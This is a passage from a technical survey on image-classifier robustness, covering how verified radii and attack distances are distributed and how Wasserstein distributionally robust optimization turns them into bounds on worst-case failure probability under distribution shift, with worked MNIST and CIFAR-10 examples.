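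Relaxation could make a log-normal distribution of distances more symmetric. More neurons are undecided at larger radii, so the relaxation may lose a larger fraction of the distance. Suppose three images have distances of 10, 20 and 40 grey levels, which are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If the verified radii are 100%, 75% and 50% of those distances, they are 10, 15 and 20, which are evenly spaced on an ordinary scale. Losses of this size are realistic, since the nonzero relaxed radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones on the one small network where Liu and colleagues computed both. But neither set of radii passed the normality test on that network, so there is no direct evidence that relaxation changes the shape in this way.

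The two findings may also conflict less than they seem to, because a small sample can fit both shapes. If a normal and a log-normal distribution have the same mean and a standard deviation of half that mean, their cumulative distributions differ by at most about 9 percentage points. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on 100 images could easily fail to reject either. The normal distribution cannot be exactly right, since it would give about 2% of the images a negative distance.

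Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images. But with fewer than 100 images in each group, the two distribution curves would have to differ by about 19 percentage points for the statistical test to detect a difference. For ten of the 12 ordinary networks, the mean verified radius was higher on training images, by up to 12%, and for the other two it was equal. All the networks were evaluated on nearly the same images, so the test images may just have been a little harder.

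### The shortest distances

When an attacker can change inputs only slightly, the images nearest to failure are the easiest to turn into errors. These images also largely determine how useful a Wasserstein failure bound is, but their part of the distribution is the hardest to estimate from small samples.

A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test barely detects errors in the fit for the inputs closest to failure. If a fitted curve puts 1% of images within some radius and the true share is 10%, the gap is only 9 percentage points, so the fit can pass even though it is wrong by a factor of ten.

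One of the networks that passed the test has six hidden layers of 256 neurons, and its verified radii on training images had a mean of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.035. A log-normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would put fewer than one image in a billion below 0.003, but the smallest verified radius among the 97 images in the sample was 0.001. A time-out is unlikely to explain this, because checking a radius of 0.003 is easy. A curve fitted to the logarithms of the radii would be somewhat wider, but such an image would still be very rare. The test did not detect the discrepancy because one image in 97 moves the cumulative curve by only about one percentage point.

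The test becomes stricter as the sample grows, and with 400 images for each of five networks it no longer supported the log-normal fit. Bosman and colleagues attribute this to the test, which they consider unsuitable for large samples of discrete data. The grid of radii may be partly responsible. On the least robust network, a single grid step of 0.002 can contain about 6% of the images, and with 400 images a gap of 6.8 percentage points is enough for rejection. But a larger sample also makes real departures from the log-normal curve easier to detect, and the test cannot separate the two causes.

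A more direct approach is to estimate a low quantile. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, summarize a network by the radius within which 5% of its correctly classified images fail. Their first method assumes nothing about the distribution's shape:

1. Sort the verified radii of n images from shortest to longest.
2. The number of images below the true 5% quantile follows a binomial distribution with n trials and a success probability of 0.05.
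3. For n = 100, this number is between 2 and 10 with a probability of 95%.
4. The quantile therefore lies between the 2nd and the 11th shortest radius.

This interval is wide, and the 1% quantile is even harder to estimate. There is a 37% chance that none of 100 images has a radius below it, so the shortest radius in the sample may be well above it. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, a lower limit for the 1% quantile with 95% confidence requires at least 299 images.

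Their second method assumes that the distances follow a log-normal distribution. On three MNIST networks, it needed about 100 images to tell reliably which of two networks had the larger 5% quantile, while the first method needed at least 200. The log-normal estimates also agreed with estimates from 850 images. The assumption therefore seems adequate at the 5% quantile for these networks, but these results do not show that it holds at the 1% or 0.1% quantile.

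A log-normal curve may fit poorly near zero, where it has almost no images. Misclassified images tend to lie just across the boundary. On one small network, Liu and colleagues found that the verified radius within which the label stays the same averaged 0.0056 for misclassified images and 0.0227 for correctly classified ones. If many misclassified images lie close to the boundary, some correctly classified ones probably do too.

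Attack results on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. Bosman and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 classified 71.1% of images correctly without an attack, 56.6% under PGD at 4 grey levels and 42.2% at 8. Its accuracy therefore fell by 14.5 points over the first four grey levels and 14.4 over the next four. A log-normal curve with a standard deviation of half its mean, matched to the result at 8 grey levels, would predict a loss of only about 3 points over the first four. Failures that the attack missed cannot explain the difference, since finding them would only increase the loss. All eight of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks lost more images in the first four grey levels than in the next four. A much wider log-normal curve could fit these numbers, but one with the spread seen on MNIST would greatly underestimate the number of fragile images.

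### Unsolved and misclassified images

Some images drop out of the sample because the verifier finishes none of their tests. Their loss can bias the sample because it isn't random. The direction of the bias is hard to predict, since a robust image may need tests at large radii, where many neurons are undecided, while a fragile one may have its boundary where the relaxation is loose.

The mean verified radius can be misleading when it covers only the images whose tests finished. Two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks had the same design, but one was trained with PGD and the other with a faster single-step attack. The mean verified radius was 0.006 for the first and 0.036 for the second, which makes the second look six times as robust. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, however, their accuracies were almost the same, at 26.4% and 25.6%. The verified means came from only 18 and 17 images, and the tests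 did not finish for more than half of the correctly classified images.

Images with time-outs are a milder problem, since their distance is known to lie within a bracket. Survival analysis has methods for such data, because researchers there may know only that an event happened between two visits. These methods usually assume that the width of the interval is unrelated to the hidden value, which is doubtful here. A safer approach is to draw two robustness curves that enclose the true one, the first from the verified radii and the second from the attack distances. Unsolved images get a verified radius of zero in the first curve and keep their attack distances in the second.

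The fits also leave out misclassified images, whose distance to failure is zero. If the classifier's accuracy is A and F(t) is the share of correctly classified images with a distance of at most t, the share of all images within t of failure is

(1 − A) + A · F(t)

The first term is a block of probability at zero, which a log-normal curve cannot represent. This block can be large. One of the 12 ordinary MNIST networks misclassified 24% of test images. The version of LipNeXt trained for a radius of 1 on ImageNet classifies only 41% of images correctly, so its median distance over all images is zero.

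Including misclassified images, whose distance to failure is zero, can also change how networks compare. Kielhöfer and colleagues found that two of their MNIST networks, one with about 1,000 neurons and one with about 3,000, were equally robust at the 5% quantile over correctly classified images. But the larger network misclassifies 5.9% of test images and the smaller one 0.4%, so over all images the larger network's 5% quantile is zero, while the smaller one's is still positive.

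### Crossing curves

The robustness curves of the same two networks cross. At a radius of 0.012 (3 grey levels), all of the smaller network's correctly classified training images were safe, compared with 93% of the larger network's. At 0.04 (10 grey levels), 49% were safe for the smaller network and 66% for the larger. The larger network has a higher mean distance to failure but also more images very close to failure.

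Large robust models show similar crossings. Scionis and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 model trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks with one trained only against L∞ attacks. Under AutoAttack at an L2 radius of 0.5, the L∞-only model had the higher robust accuracy, 71.1% to 58.9%, but at larger radii the other model did better. Their mean L2 attack distances differed by less than 2%, so comparing the means would miss the 12-point gap at 0.5. When the researchers ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten different L2 radii, 17 of them moved by at least five places. All these curves come from attacks, so they show upper bounds, and a stronger attack could move or remove a crossing.

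### Whether the same images are fragile on every network

An image's fragility depends partly on the network, so distances measured on one network may not carry over to another. Bosman and colleagues ranked images by verified radius on each network and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Over all pairs of the 12 ordinary MNIST networks, the correlation averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images.

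The correlation was highest between networks with similar designs, up to 0.82 on training images. It was lowest for the two networks with crossing curves, at 0.18 on training images and 0.13 on test images. One pair dropped from 0.74 on training images to 0.27 on test images. Bosman and colleagues suggest that training makes networks similarly robust on the images they have all seen, but less so on new ones. With fewer than 100 images per comparison, the correlation for any single pair is uncertain by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The averages still clearly show that fragility depends on both the image and the network, so each new network needs its own measurements.

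### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Even networks with the same design and training data can give very different verification results. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random choices in training. They stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4%, so the accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.06 percentage points. They ran alpha-beta-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, allowing five minutes per test.

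| L∞ radius | Mean share of images verified | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The choice of images does not explain these differences. Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves, and the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviations were smaller, at 5 to 12 points, and the correlation between halves was as low as 0.31 at one radius.

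The spread looks less extreme when measured in radii. The mean share verified falls by about 30 percentage points for every 0.001 of radius, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a shift in radius of about 0.001, or a quarter of a grey level.

The steepness also suggests that the verifier, not the distance to failure, causes most of the drop. On the ordinary MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues measured, mean verified radii were 7 to 35 grey levels and varied widely between images. In Le and Cao's tests, most of the drop happens within half a grey level, at a radius of about 2. It is unlikely that most images have their nearest failure there. More probably, the tests start to exceed the five-minute limit at nearly the same radius for most images, and this radius depends on the seed. Attack distances for the same ten networks would help settle this.

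Le and Cao also warn that many published improvements in certified robustness may be no larger than the variation between seeds. In 11 papers without confidence intervals, the largest improvement was 9.85 points. Most of those papers concern networks built or trained to be certifiable. The seed may matter less for these than for ordinary networks, whose verification depends more on the solver's speed. Still, readers cannot tell from one trained network how much of an improvement comes from the method rather than the seed.

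## How distances to failure determine the worst-case failure probability

The images a classifier receives in use rarely match its test images exactly. A new camera may take slightly darker pictures, or winter may bring more fog, and the error rate may rise. If we know each test image's distance to failure, we can calculate the highest possible error rate under any shift of a given average size.

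The calculation comes from distributionally robust optimization, the study of decisions under the worst distribution in a given set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the field to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Here, the set contains every distribution close to the observed data.

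### Transport cost and the Wasserstein ball

A test set of N images defines a reference distribution P, which gives each image a probability of 1/N. To turn P into another distribution Q, one moves probability mass from some images to others. Moving a unit of mass from x to x′ costs ‖x − x′‖, in the same norm as the distance to failure. A transport plan specifies how much mass goes from each image to each other image, and the Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

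W(P, Q) = min over plans from P to Q of the mean of ‖x − x′‖

The Wasserstein ball contains every distribution Q with W(P, Q) ≤ B, where the shift budget B limits only the average change per input. If a camera darkens every image by one grey level, W(P, Q) is at most 1/255 in L∞. The same bound holds if the camera darkens one image in ten by ten grey levels and leaves the rest unchanged.

The moved probability mass keeps its original label. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, enforce this by assigning an infinite distance to any change of label. Every distribution Q in the ball therefore has the same class proportions as the test set. If a tenth of the test images show trucks, a tenth of the images under every Q also show trucks.

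A common alternative is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same image and ignores how far apart different images are. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, point out that a Kullback-Leibler ball around a finite sample contains only distributions on the sampled points, so a ball around a test set would exclude every distribution that includes altered images. They also compare the grey-level histogram of a low-contrast photograph with those of the true scene and of a version too dark to show much detail. By Kullback-Leibler divergence, the dark version is closer to the photograph (2.33, against 5.05 for the true scene), but by Wasserstein distance, the true scene is closer (30.7, against 84.0 for the dark version).

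The worst-case failure probability V(B) is the highest probability of error under any distribution in the ball, where each piece of mass is judged by the label it carries.

### The duality formula

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but finding the worst one requires a search over only one number. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved this for a very general class of problems, including the probability that an insurer runs out of money. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, applied the result to classifiers. With r(x) as the distance to failure, it becomes

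V(B) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λB + mean of max(1 − λr(x), 0) }

where the mean is over the reference distribution. The number λ acts as a price per unit of distance. If a failure is worth 1, moving x into the failure region pays off only when λr(x) is less than 1.

The general proof is long, but a short argument is enough for distances to failure. It starts with any plan whose average cost is at most B and any λ ≥ 0.

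1. If the plan moves mass from x to an image in the failure region, the cost is at least r(x). The failure (counted as 1) minus λ times the cost is then at most 1 − λr(x).
2. If the mass ends up outside the failure region, the failure counts as 0, and subtracting λ times the cost leaves at most 0.
3. In either case, the result is at most max(1 − λr(x), 0).
4. Averaging over all the mass shows that the failure probability minus λB is at most the mean of max(1 − λr(x), 0).

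So every λ gives an upper bound on V(B). We still need to show that some plan reaches the smallest of these bounds.

### The greedy rule

All failures count equally, so the best plan starts with the inputs closest to failure and moves each to its nearest failure until the budget runs out. Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong use none of the budget. If the remaining budget is too small to move all of the next input's mass, the plan moves only a fraction of it. Ho-Nguyen and Wright identify this as the fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag with the most valuable goods per unit of weight and may cut the last item.

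The greedy plan reaches the bound. Let t be the distance at which the budget runs out, and set λ = 1/t. For mass that the plan moves, λr(x) is at most 1, so λr(x) + max(1 − λr(x), 0) equals 1. For mass that stays put, r(x) is at least t, so max(1 − λr(x), 0) is zero. Averaging over all the mass therefore gives the plan a failure probability of λB plus the mean of max(1 − λr(x), 0). If the budget is large enough to move everything, the plan's failure probability is 1, which matches the bound at λ = 0.

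Suppose an attack finds failures at these distances from ten test images:

0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15

We treat them for now as the true distances. An average budget of 0.01 allows a total movement of 0.10 across the ten images. The misclassified image needs no movement, and the next three need 0.09 together. The remaining 0.01 is enough to move a fifth of the weight of an image at distance 0.05. In total, 4.2 of the ten images count as failures, so V(0.01) = 0.42.

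The duality formula gives the same result:

| λ | λB | Mean of max(1 − λr, 0) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The minimum is at λ = 20, or 1/0.05, as the argument above predicts.

Moving a fifth of an image splits its probability of 0.1 into 0.02 for the failing version and 0.08 for the original, as if the camera altered this picture one time in five. Two images are at distance 0.05, and the plan can split either one. Blanchet and Murthy instead treat all images at the last distance alike, which here means moving a tenth of each. Gao and Kleywegt show that a worst-case distribution never needs more than one split image. With 10,000 test images, the split affects V by less than 0.0001.

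When the distances vary continuously, no splitting is needed, and Blanchet and Murthy show that V(B) is the share of inputs with a distance of at most t. The worst-case failure probability under the shift is therefore the ordinary probability of an enlarged failure region, which includes everything within t of an error. In the example, 40% of the images have a distance below 0.05 and 60% have a distance of at most 0.05. The worst-case probability of 0.42 lies between these two shares.

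The greedy rule can also be used in reverse to find the budget needed to reach a failure probability ρ. This budget is ρ times the mean distance to failure of the fraction ρ of inputs nearest to failure. For the ten images and ρ = 0.5, the nearest five have a mean distance of 0.028, so the budget is 0.014. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that V(B) is at most ρ exactly when the budget needed to reach ρ is at least B. They call the mean distance of the nearest inputs a conditional value-at-risk, a term from finance for the average of the worst outcomes.

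At very small budgets, a single image can determine how much V(B) exceeds the ordinary error rate. Until the most fragile correctly classified image has moved completely, V(B) is the ordinary error rate plus B divided by that image's distance to failure. In the example, this holds up to B = 0.002, and each additional 0.001 of budget raises the failure probability by 0.05. At B = 0.01, the next image is 0.05 from failure, so another 0.001 raises the probability by only 0.02.

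### From brackets on distances to a bracket on the probability

For most networks we know only a verified radius v(x) and an attack distance a(x) on either side of r(x). Fortunately, V(B) can only fall or stay the same when distances grow. For any fixed λ, the term max(1 − λr(x), 0) doesn't increase when r(x) increases. The whole expression then can't increase for any λ, so its minimum can't either. Since v(x) ≤ r(x) ≤ a(x) for every input,

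V computed from attack distances ≤ V(B) ≤ V computed from verified radii

Verified radii therefore give a certified upper bound on the worst-case failure probability, and attack distances give a lower bound. The lower bound comes with a concrete distribution of original images and failures found by the attack, so anyone can check its transport cost and error rate. The upper bound is guaranteed only if the proofs behind the verified radii it uses are correct.

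In the ten-image example, suppose each verified radius is half the attack distance:

0, 0.01, 0.015, 0.02, 0.025, 0.025, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.075

The total budget of 0.10 now covers the first six images, which together use 0.095. The remaining 0.005 covers a sixth of the image at 0.03. The certified bound is 6.17/10, or about 0.617, and the true worst-case failure probability lies between 0.42 and 0.617.

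The budget runs out at a radius of 0.03, so verifying the last four images beyond that radius doesn't change the certified bound. The greedy rule counts an image with a verified radius of zero as a failure without using any of the budget. If that were true of the most robust of the ten images, the certified bound would rise from 0.617 to 0.717. When an attack finds no failure for an image, the lower bound on the failure probability treats that image's distance as infinite, which is valid but weakens the bound.

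Many studies publish accuracies at one radius t instead of individual distances. These also give bounds on V(B). At most a share B/t of the mass can move farther than t, so

V(B) ≤ 1 − verified accuracy at t + B/t

The lower bound is the ordinary error rate plus the mass that the budget can move into failures the attack found within t. This added mass is B/t, or all the vulnerable mass if that is less. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT network for CIFAR-10 has an ordinary accuracy of 79.2%, an accuracy under attack of 68.4% and a verified accuracy of 65.1% at an L∞ radius of two grey levels. For an average shift of 0.2 grey levels, B/t is 10%. The worst-case failure probability is therefore at least 20.8% + 10% = 30.8% and at most 34.9% + 10% = 44.9%. Individual distances would narrow this range, because the single-radius bounds use only whether each distance exceeds t.

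### What the gap ratio does to the budget

In the example, halving every distance had the same effect as doubling the budget. With the original attack distances and a total budget of 0.20, the greedy rule uses 0.19 to move the first six images and the remaining 0.01 to move a sixth of the image at distance 0.06. The worst-case failure probability is again 0.617.

This holds for any gap ratio k that is the same for all inputs. Substitute v(x) = a(x)/k into the formula and write λ as kμ. Then λB becomes μkB and λv(x) becomes μa(x), so the certified bound is

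min over μ ≥ 0 of { μ(kB) + mean of max(1 − μa(x), 0) }

which is the attack-based value at a budget of kB. Equivalently, if attacks can force a failure probability of 42% with a certain budget, verification can guarantee a limit of 42% only for a budget k times smaller. With a gap ratio of 2.8, the ratio of mean distances on one of Salman and colleagues' MNIST networks, a guarantee would cover only a little over a third of that budget.

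The failure probability usually rises by less than a factor of k. For each λ, the expression in the duality formula is a straight line in B, and the minimum of straight lines is concave, so multiplying the budget by k multiplies the increase over the ordinary error rate by at most k. In the example, the ordinary error rate is 0.10, and the shift adds 0.32 when computed from the attack distances and 0.517 when computed from the verified radii. The second increase is 1.6 times the first, for a gap ratio of 2.

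In practice, gap ratios differ between inputs. If none exceeds k, the certified bound at B is at most the attack-based value at kB, because replacing every v(x) with a(x)/k, which is no larger, can only raise the certified bound. Inputs with a verified radius of zero break this condition, but they add at most their share of the test set to the bound. A few such images among thousands therefore raise the certified bound only slightly, although they make the average gap ratio infinite.

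### Higher orders and robust accuracy

The definition so far uses the Wasserstein distance of order 1. For order p, mass moved a distance s contributes sᵖ, and the average contribution may not exceed Bᵖ. Raising p gives long moves relatively more weight, so the ball shrinks. The greedy rule still moves the nearest inputs first, but with sᵖ in place of s. For the ten images with p = 2 and B = 0.01, the contributions can total at most 0.001. Moving the image at 0.02 uses 0.0004, and the remaining 0.0006 is enough to move two thirds of the mass of the image at 0.03, so the failure probability is 0.27. The scaling rule for gap ratios holds for every order.

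At infinite Wasserstein order, no mass may move farther than B. Images no longer share a budget, and Le and colleagues show that the problem separates into one attack per image. The worst-case failure probability is the share of images whose distance to failure is at most B, which equals one minus the robust accuracy at radius B. For the ten images it is only 0.10, because every correctly classified image is at least 0.02 from failure.

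At the same B, a shift of order 1 is therefore at least as harmful as a fixed-radius attack, and often much more harmful. Le and colleagues measured the difference on three ResNet-18 networks in L∞. The table gives the highest failure probability that any attack they compared reached, so each value is a lower bound on the worst-case failure probability.

| Data | B | Ordinary error rate | Infinite order | Order 2 | Order 1 |
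|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 15% | 44% | 75% | 87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 35% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 47% | 75% | 97% | 100% |

Their formulation doesn't limit pixel values to the range 0 to 1, so the figures for orders 1 and 2 may be somewhat higher than they would be for valid images.

The best attack also depends on the order. On the CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy the most at infinite order, to 55.5%. At order 2, it left an accuracy of 35.0% even after Le and colleagues refined its failures by bisection and chose the best distribution of mass. Their own search left only 25.2% and took 4 minutes, compared with 104 for AutoAttack. Their search steps each image towards three rival classes, bisects the last step before each error and keeps the closest failure. AutoAttack looks for any failure within a fixed radius, which is enough at infinite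 order, but at order 2 a closer failure leaves more of the budget for other images.

Accuracy under attack also depends on where the budget is used. An earlier attack for Wasserstein balls moves each image's whole mass to one altered version, and it reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 46.7% at order 2. Le and colleagues supplemented the same attack with failures found by bisection and a second run with a larger budget, then optimized the distribution of mass, which reduced accuracy to 31.4%.

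Some methods maximize the average cross-entropy loss over the ball instead of the failure probability. This can misrank classifiers, even without a shift. Suppose a two-class classifier always gives the correct class a probability of 50.1%. It never errs, and its average loss is 0.691. Another gives the correct class 49.9% on 90% of the images and 99.9% on the rest. It errs 90% of the time, but its average loss is lower, at 0.626. Le and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur at every positive budget and every order. They also prove that a loss always ranks classifiers by worst-case failure probability only if it is a positive multiple of the error count plus a constant for each label.

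### From a finite sample to the population

The results so far concern shifts away from the test images. A developer usually cares about shifts away from the population the test images came from, which a sample of N images represents imperfectly.

One remedy is to enlarge the ball until it probably contains the population. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, use a theorem on how quickly samples approach their source. For N independent samples with m values each, and m greater than 2, the population lies within a distance of

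B_N = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂N) )^(1/m)

of the sample with probability at least 1 − β, once N is large enough. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on how spread out the population is. By the triangle inequality, any distribution within B of the population is then within B + B_N of the sample. A certified bound at the larger budget therefore covers shifts away from the population.

For images, this extra budget is too large to be useful. It shrinks like N^(−1/m), and a CIFAR-10 image has m = 3,072 values, so halving B_N would take more than 10^924 times as many images. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call the radius over-conservative in practice, because the known values of c₁ and c₂ give a larger ball than necessary and the bound may hold even when the population lies outside the ball. They recommend choosing the radius by resampling the data or by cross-validation, but this lacks the same guarantee.

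The dimension causes no such problem if the classifier is fixed before anyone draws the test images. V(B) depends on the images only through their distances to failure, and a distance is a single number. Let G(t) be the share of inputs with a distance of at most t, which is one minus the robustness curve. With t = 1/λ, the duality formula becomes

V(B) = min over t > 0 of (B + area under G from 0 to t) / t

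The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the curve G for a sample can be from the curve for the population. With probability at least 1 − β, the population's curve is nowhere higher than the sample's by more than

η = √( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

for any β up to 1/2. The area up to t then grows by at most ηt, and dividing by t leaves an error of at most η. The population's worst-case failure probability is therefore at most the sample's plus η, for all budgets at once and whatever the number of pixels. The same argument in the other direction shows that it is at least the sample's minus η, again with probability at least 1 − β.

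With β = 0.05, η is 0.012 for 10,000 images, 0.039 for 1,000 and 0.12 for 100. If 1,000 test images had the same mix of distances as the ten in the example, the population's worst-case failure probability at a budget of 0.01 would lie between 0.38 and 0.66 with at least 90% confidence. For the ten images themselves, η is 0.39 and the upper limit exceeds 1.

This correction requires test images drawn independently from the population and not used in training. A network may be more robust on its training images than on new ones, so using their distances would make the population look safer than it is. The guarantee of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn doesn't have this restriction, because if the enlarged ball contains the population, the bound holds for every classifier, including one trained on the same images.

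## When a Wasserstein failure bound is vacuous and when it is informative

An upper bound of 100% on the failure probability is vacuous because it holds for every classifier. A bound of 30% is little more useful if the classifier must fail less than 1% of the time. How useful the bound is depends on the shift budget, the distances to failure and the acceptable failure rate. For order 1, where the budget limits the average movement, the greedy rule gives two thresholds.

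### Two thresholds

The budget B limits the average distance that inputs can be moved. Once B reaches the mean distance to failure, every input can be moved to its nearest failure, so every input fails under the worst distribution and V(B) = 1. The best λ in the duality formula is then zero, which Blanchet and Murthy also interpret to mean that the budget is large enough to move all the mass.

The bound is usually too high to be useful well before that. V(B) is concave and reaches 1 at the mean distance, so for any smaller budget

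V(B) ≥ B / (mean distance to failure)

A budget of half the mean distance therefore makes at least half of the inputs fail.

The second threshold matters when the failure probability must stay below a small target q. The budget that reaches q is q times the mean distance of the fraction q of inputs nearest to failure. That mean is no larger than t_q, the distance that a fraction q of inputs fall below. The budget must therefore satisfy

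B < q · t_q

A smaller target reduces both factors, because fewer inputs are allowed to fail and those few are the most fragile. Misclassified inputs make the condition stricter. If the ordinary error rate e is above q, no budget is small enough. Otherwise q − e replaces q as the first factor.

No training method can raise these thresholds indefinitely, because pixel values are bounded. Every image is at most 0.5 from uniform mid-grey in L∞, so only images of the class that the classifier assigns to the grey image can have a larger distance to failure. Their distance is at most 1, provided the classifier uses more than one label. With ten equally common classes, the mean distance is therefore at most 0.55. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the budget is at most 0.000055, or about a seventieth of a grey level.

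Insurers face a similar problem with rare, large claims. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) studies the worst-case probability that a positive quantity exceeds a high level x. If the budget B limits the average distance that values move, this probability approaches B/x for large x. It does not depend on how rare such values are under the reference distribution, as long as that distribution's tail falls faster than 1/x. For example, if the reference probability of exceeding x is x⁻³, it is one in a billion at x = 1,000, but the worst-case probability with a budget of 1 is about one in a thousand. Birghila and colleagues conclude that Wasserstein bounds on rare events are conservative. Bounds based on divergences such as Kullback-Leibler follow the reference tail more closely.

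### A log-normal example

Suppose the distances to failure are log-normal with a median of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels in L∞. Let the log-spread, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the distance, be 0.5. About two thirds of the inputs then have distances between 0.030 and 0.082. The mean distance is 0.05 × e^(0.125) = 0.0567, and the budget that produces a failure probability ρ is

B = 0.0567 × Φ(Φ⁻¹(ρ) − 0.5)

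where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A budget of 0.001, a quarter of a grey level, gives a worst-case failure probability of 5.4%. A budget of 0.01 gives 33%.

| Worst-case failure probability | Budget | Budget in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.057 | 14 |
| 50% | 0.017 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 0.0021 | 0.54 |
| 1% | 0.00013 | 0.034 |
| 0.1% | 0.0000094 | 0.0024 |
| 0.01% | 0.0000007 | 0.00018 |

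The budget for a target of 1 in 10,000 is 7 in 10 million. A shift that changes only one image in 10,000 by two grey levels exceeds it. The rule B < q · t_q gives a similar limit of 7.8 in 10 million, since t_q is 0.0078.

The budgets for small failure probabilities depend heavily on the spread of the distances. If the log-spread is 1 instead of 0.5 and the median stays the same, the mean distance rises from 0.057 to 0.082, so the bound reaches 1 at a larger budget. But the budget at which the bound reaches 1 in 10,000 falls to about 10⁻⁷, because more inputs are very close to failure. Small samples measure this part of the distribution worst.

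### Measured MNIST networks

Figures from Bosman and colleagues allow the same calculation for real networks. One of their fully connected MNIST networks, with 1,600 neurons and ordinary training, has a mean verified radius of 0.072 on training images, with a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal distribution with these values has a median of 0.064, and the log of the radius has a standard deviation of 0.50. Both are close to the values in the example. The network also misclassifies 4.4% of test images, whose distance to failure is zero. Including them gives a worst-case failure probability of 8.8% at a budget of 0.001 and 32% at 0.01.

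Log-normal curves often fit adversarially trained networks poorly, but a direct count is enough to bound the failure probability of one such network, a convolutional MNIST network with 8,000 neurons trained on adversarial examples at a radius of 0.3. It still classifies 93% of test images correctly under a PGD attack at that radius, so its median attack distance is above 0.3. The published verified radii cover 98 of 100 test images, and the smallest is 0.137. A budget of 0.01 allows a total movement of 1 across the 100 images. Each of the 98 must move at least 0.137 to fail, so at most 1/0.137 = 7.3 of them can fail. Counting the other two as failures gives a worst-case failure probability of at most 9.3% for these images.

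The same design with ordinary training has verified radii for all 100 images, the smallest of which is 0.047.

| MNIST network | Bound at B = 0.001 | Bound at B = 0.01 | Budget at which every image fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary training (log-normal fit) | 8.8% | 32% | 0.069 |
| Convolutional, ordinary training (direct count) | 2.1% | 21% | 0.127 to 0.143 |
| Convolutional, adversarial training (direct count) | 2.7% | 9.3% | 0.28 to 0.33 |

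The ranges in the last column come from the brackets, since the mean distance lies between the mean verified radius and the mean upper end of the brackets. The direct counts use only the smallest verified radius, so using the full list of radii would give smaller bounds.

The small sample matters more here than the shift. With 100 images, the correction from the sample to the population adds 12 percentage points at 95% confidence, which raises the bound from 9.3% to 21%.

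### What attacks and verification can settle

Attack distances can prove that no useful bound is possible, because they give a lower limit on the worst-case failure probability and no verifier can certify a bound below it. Bosman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with ordinary training classifies 88.4% of test images correctly, but only 0.4% under a PGD attack at 4 grey levels and practically none at 8. The mean attack distance over all images is therefore at most about 3.6 grey levels, and at that budget practically every image fails in the worst case. At a budget of one grey level, at least 37% fail. The true figure is probably much higher, because this calculation treats every correctly classified image that fails within 4 grey levels as exactly 4 away.

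The PGD-trained version of this network misclassifies 28.9% of images without any attack. Another 14.5% fail within 4 grey levels, and 14.4% more fail between 4 and 8. With a budget of one grey level averaged over all images, making the 14.5% fail uses at most 0.58. The remaining 0.42 is enough to make a further 5.2% fail at 8 grey levels each. The worst-case failure probability is therefore at least 48%.

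Only verified radii can prove that the bound is informative, as they do for the adversarially trained MNIST network at a budget of 0.01. A low value from attacks is not enough, because a better attack might find closer failures.

Verified radii cannot show that a useful bound is impossible. On an adversarially trained traffic sign network, the verifier crashed so often that almost all verified radii were zero, so the certified bound was close to 100% at every budget. PGD attacks on the same network show only that at least 33% of images fail at a budget of half a grey level. The true failure rate at that budget could be anywhere between 33% and the certified bound, so better verification might give a useful bound.

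It therefore makes sense to run attacks first, since they take much less compute than verification. If the attack-based value at the expected budget is already unacceptable, verification cannot help. Otherwise, the next step is to check whether the verified radii are large enough to confirm that the value is acceptable.

### How large real shifts are

To interpret these budgets, we need to know how far real shifts move images. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* that if a shift alters each image but keeps its label, the average size of the alteration is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance. For small alterations the two are normally equal, because each altered image is much closer to its own original than to any other image.

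Simple arithmetic gives the L∞ size of some common changes:

| Change to an image | L∞ size in grey levels |
|---|---|
| Rounding pixel values to whole grey levels | 0.5 |
| Gaussian sensor noise with a standard deviation of 1 grey level, 32 × 32 colour image | about 3.7 |
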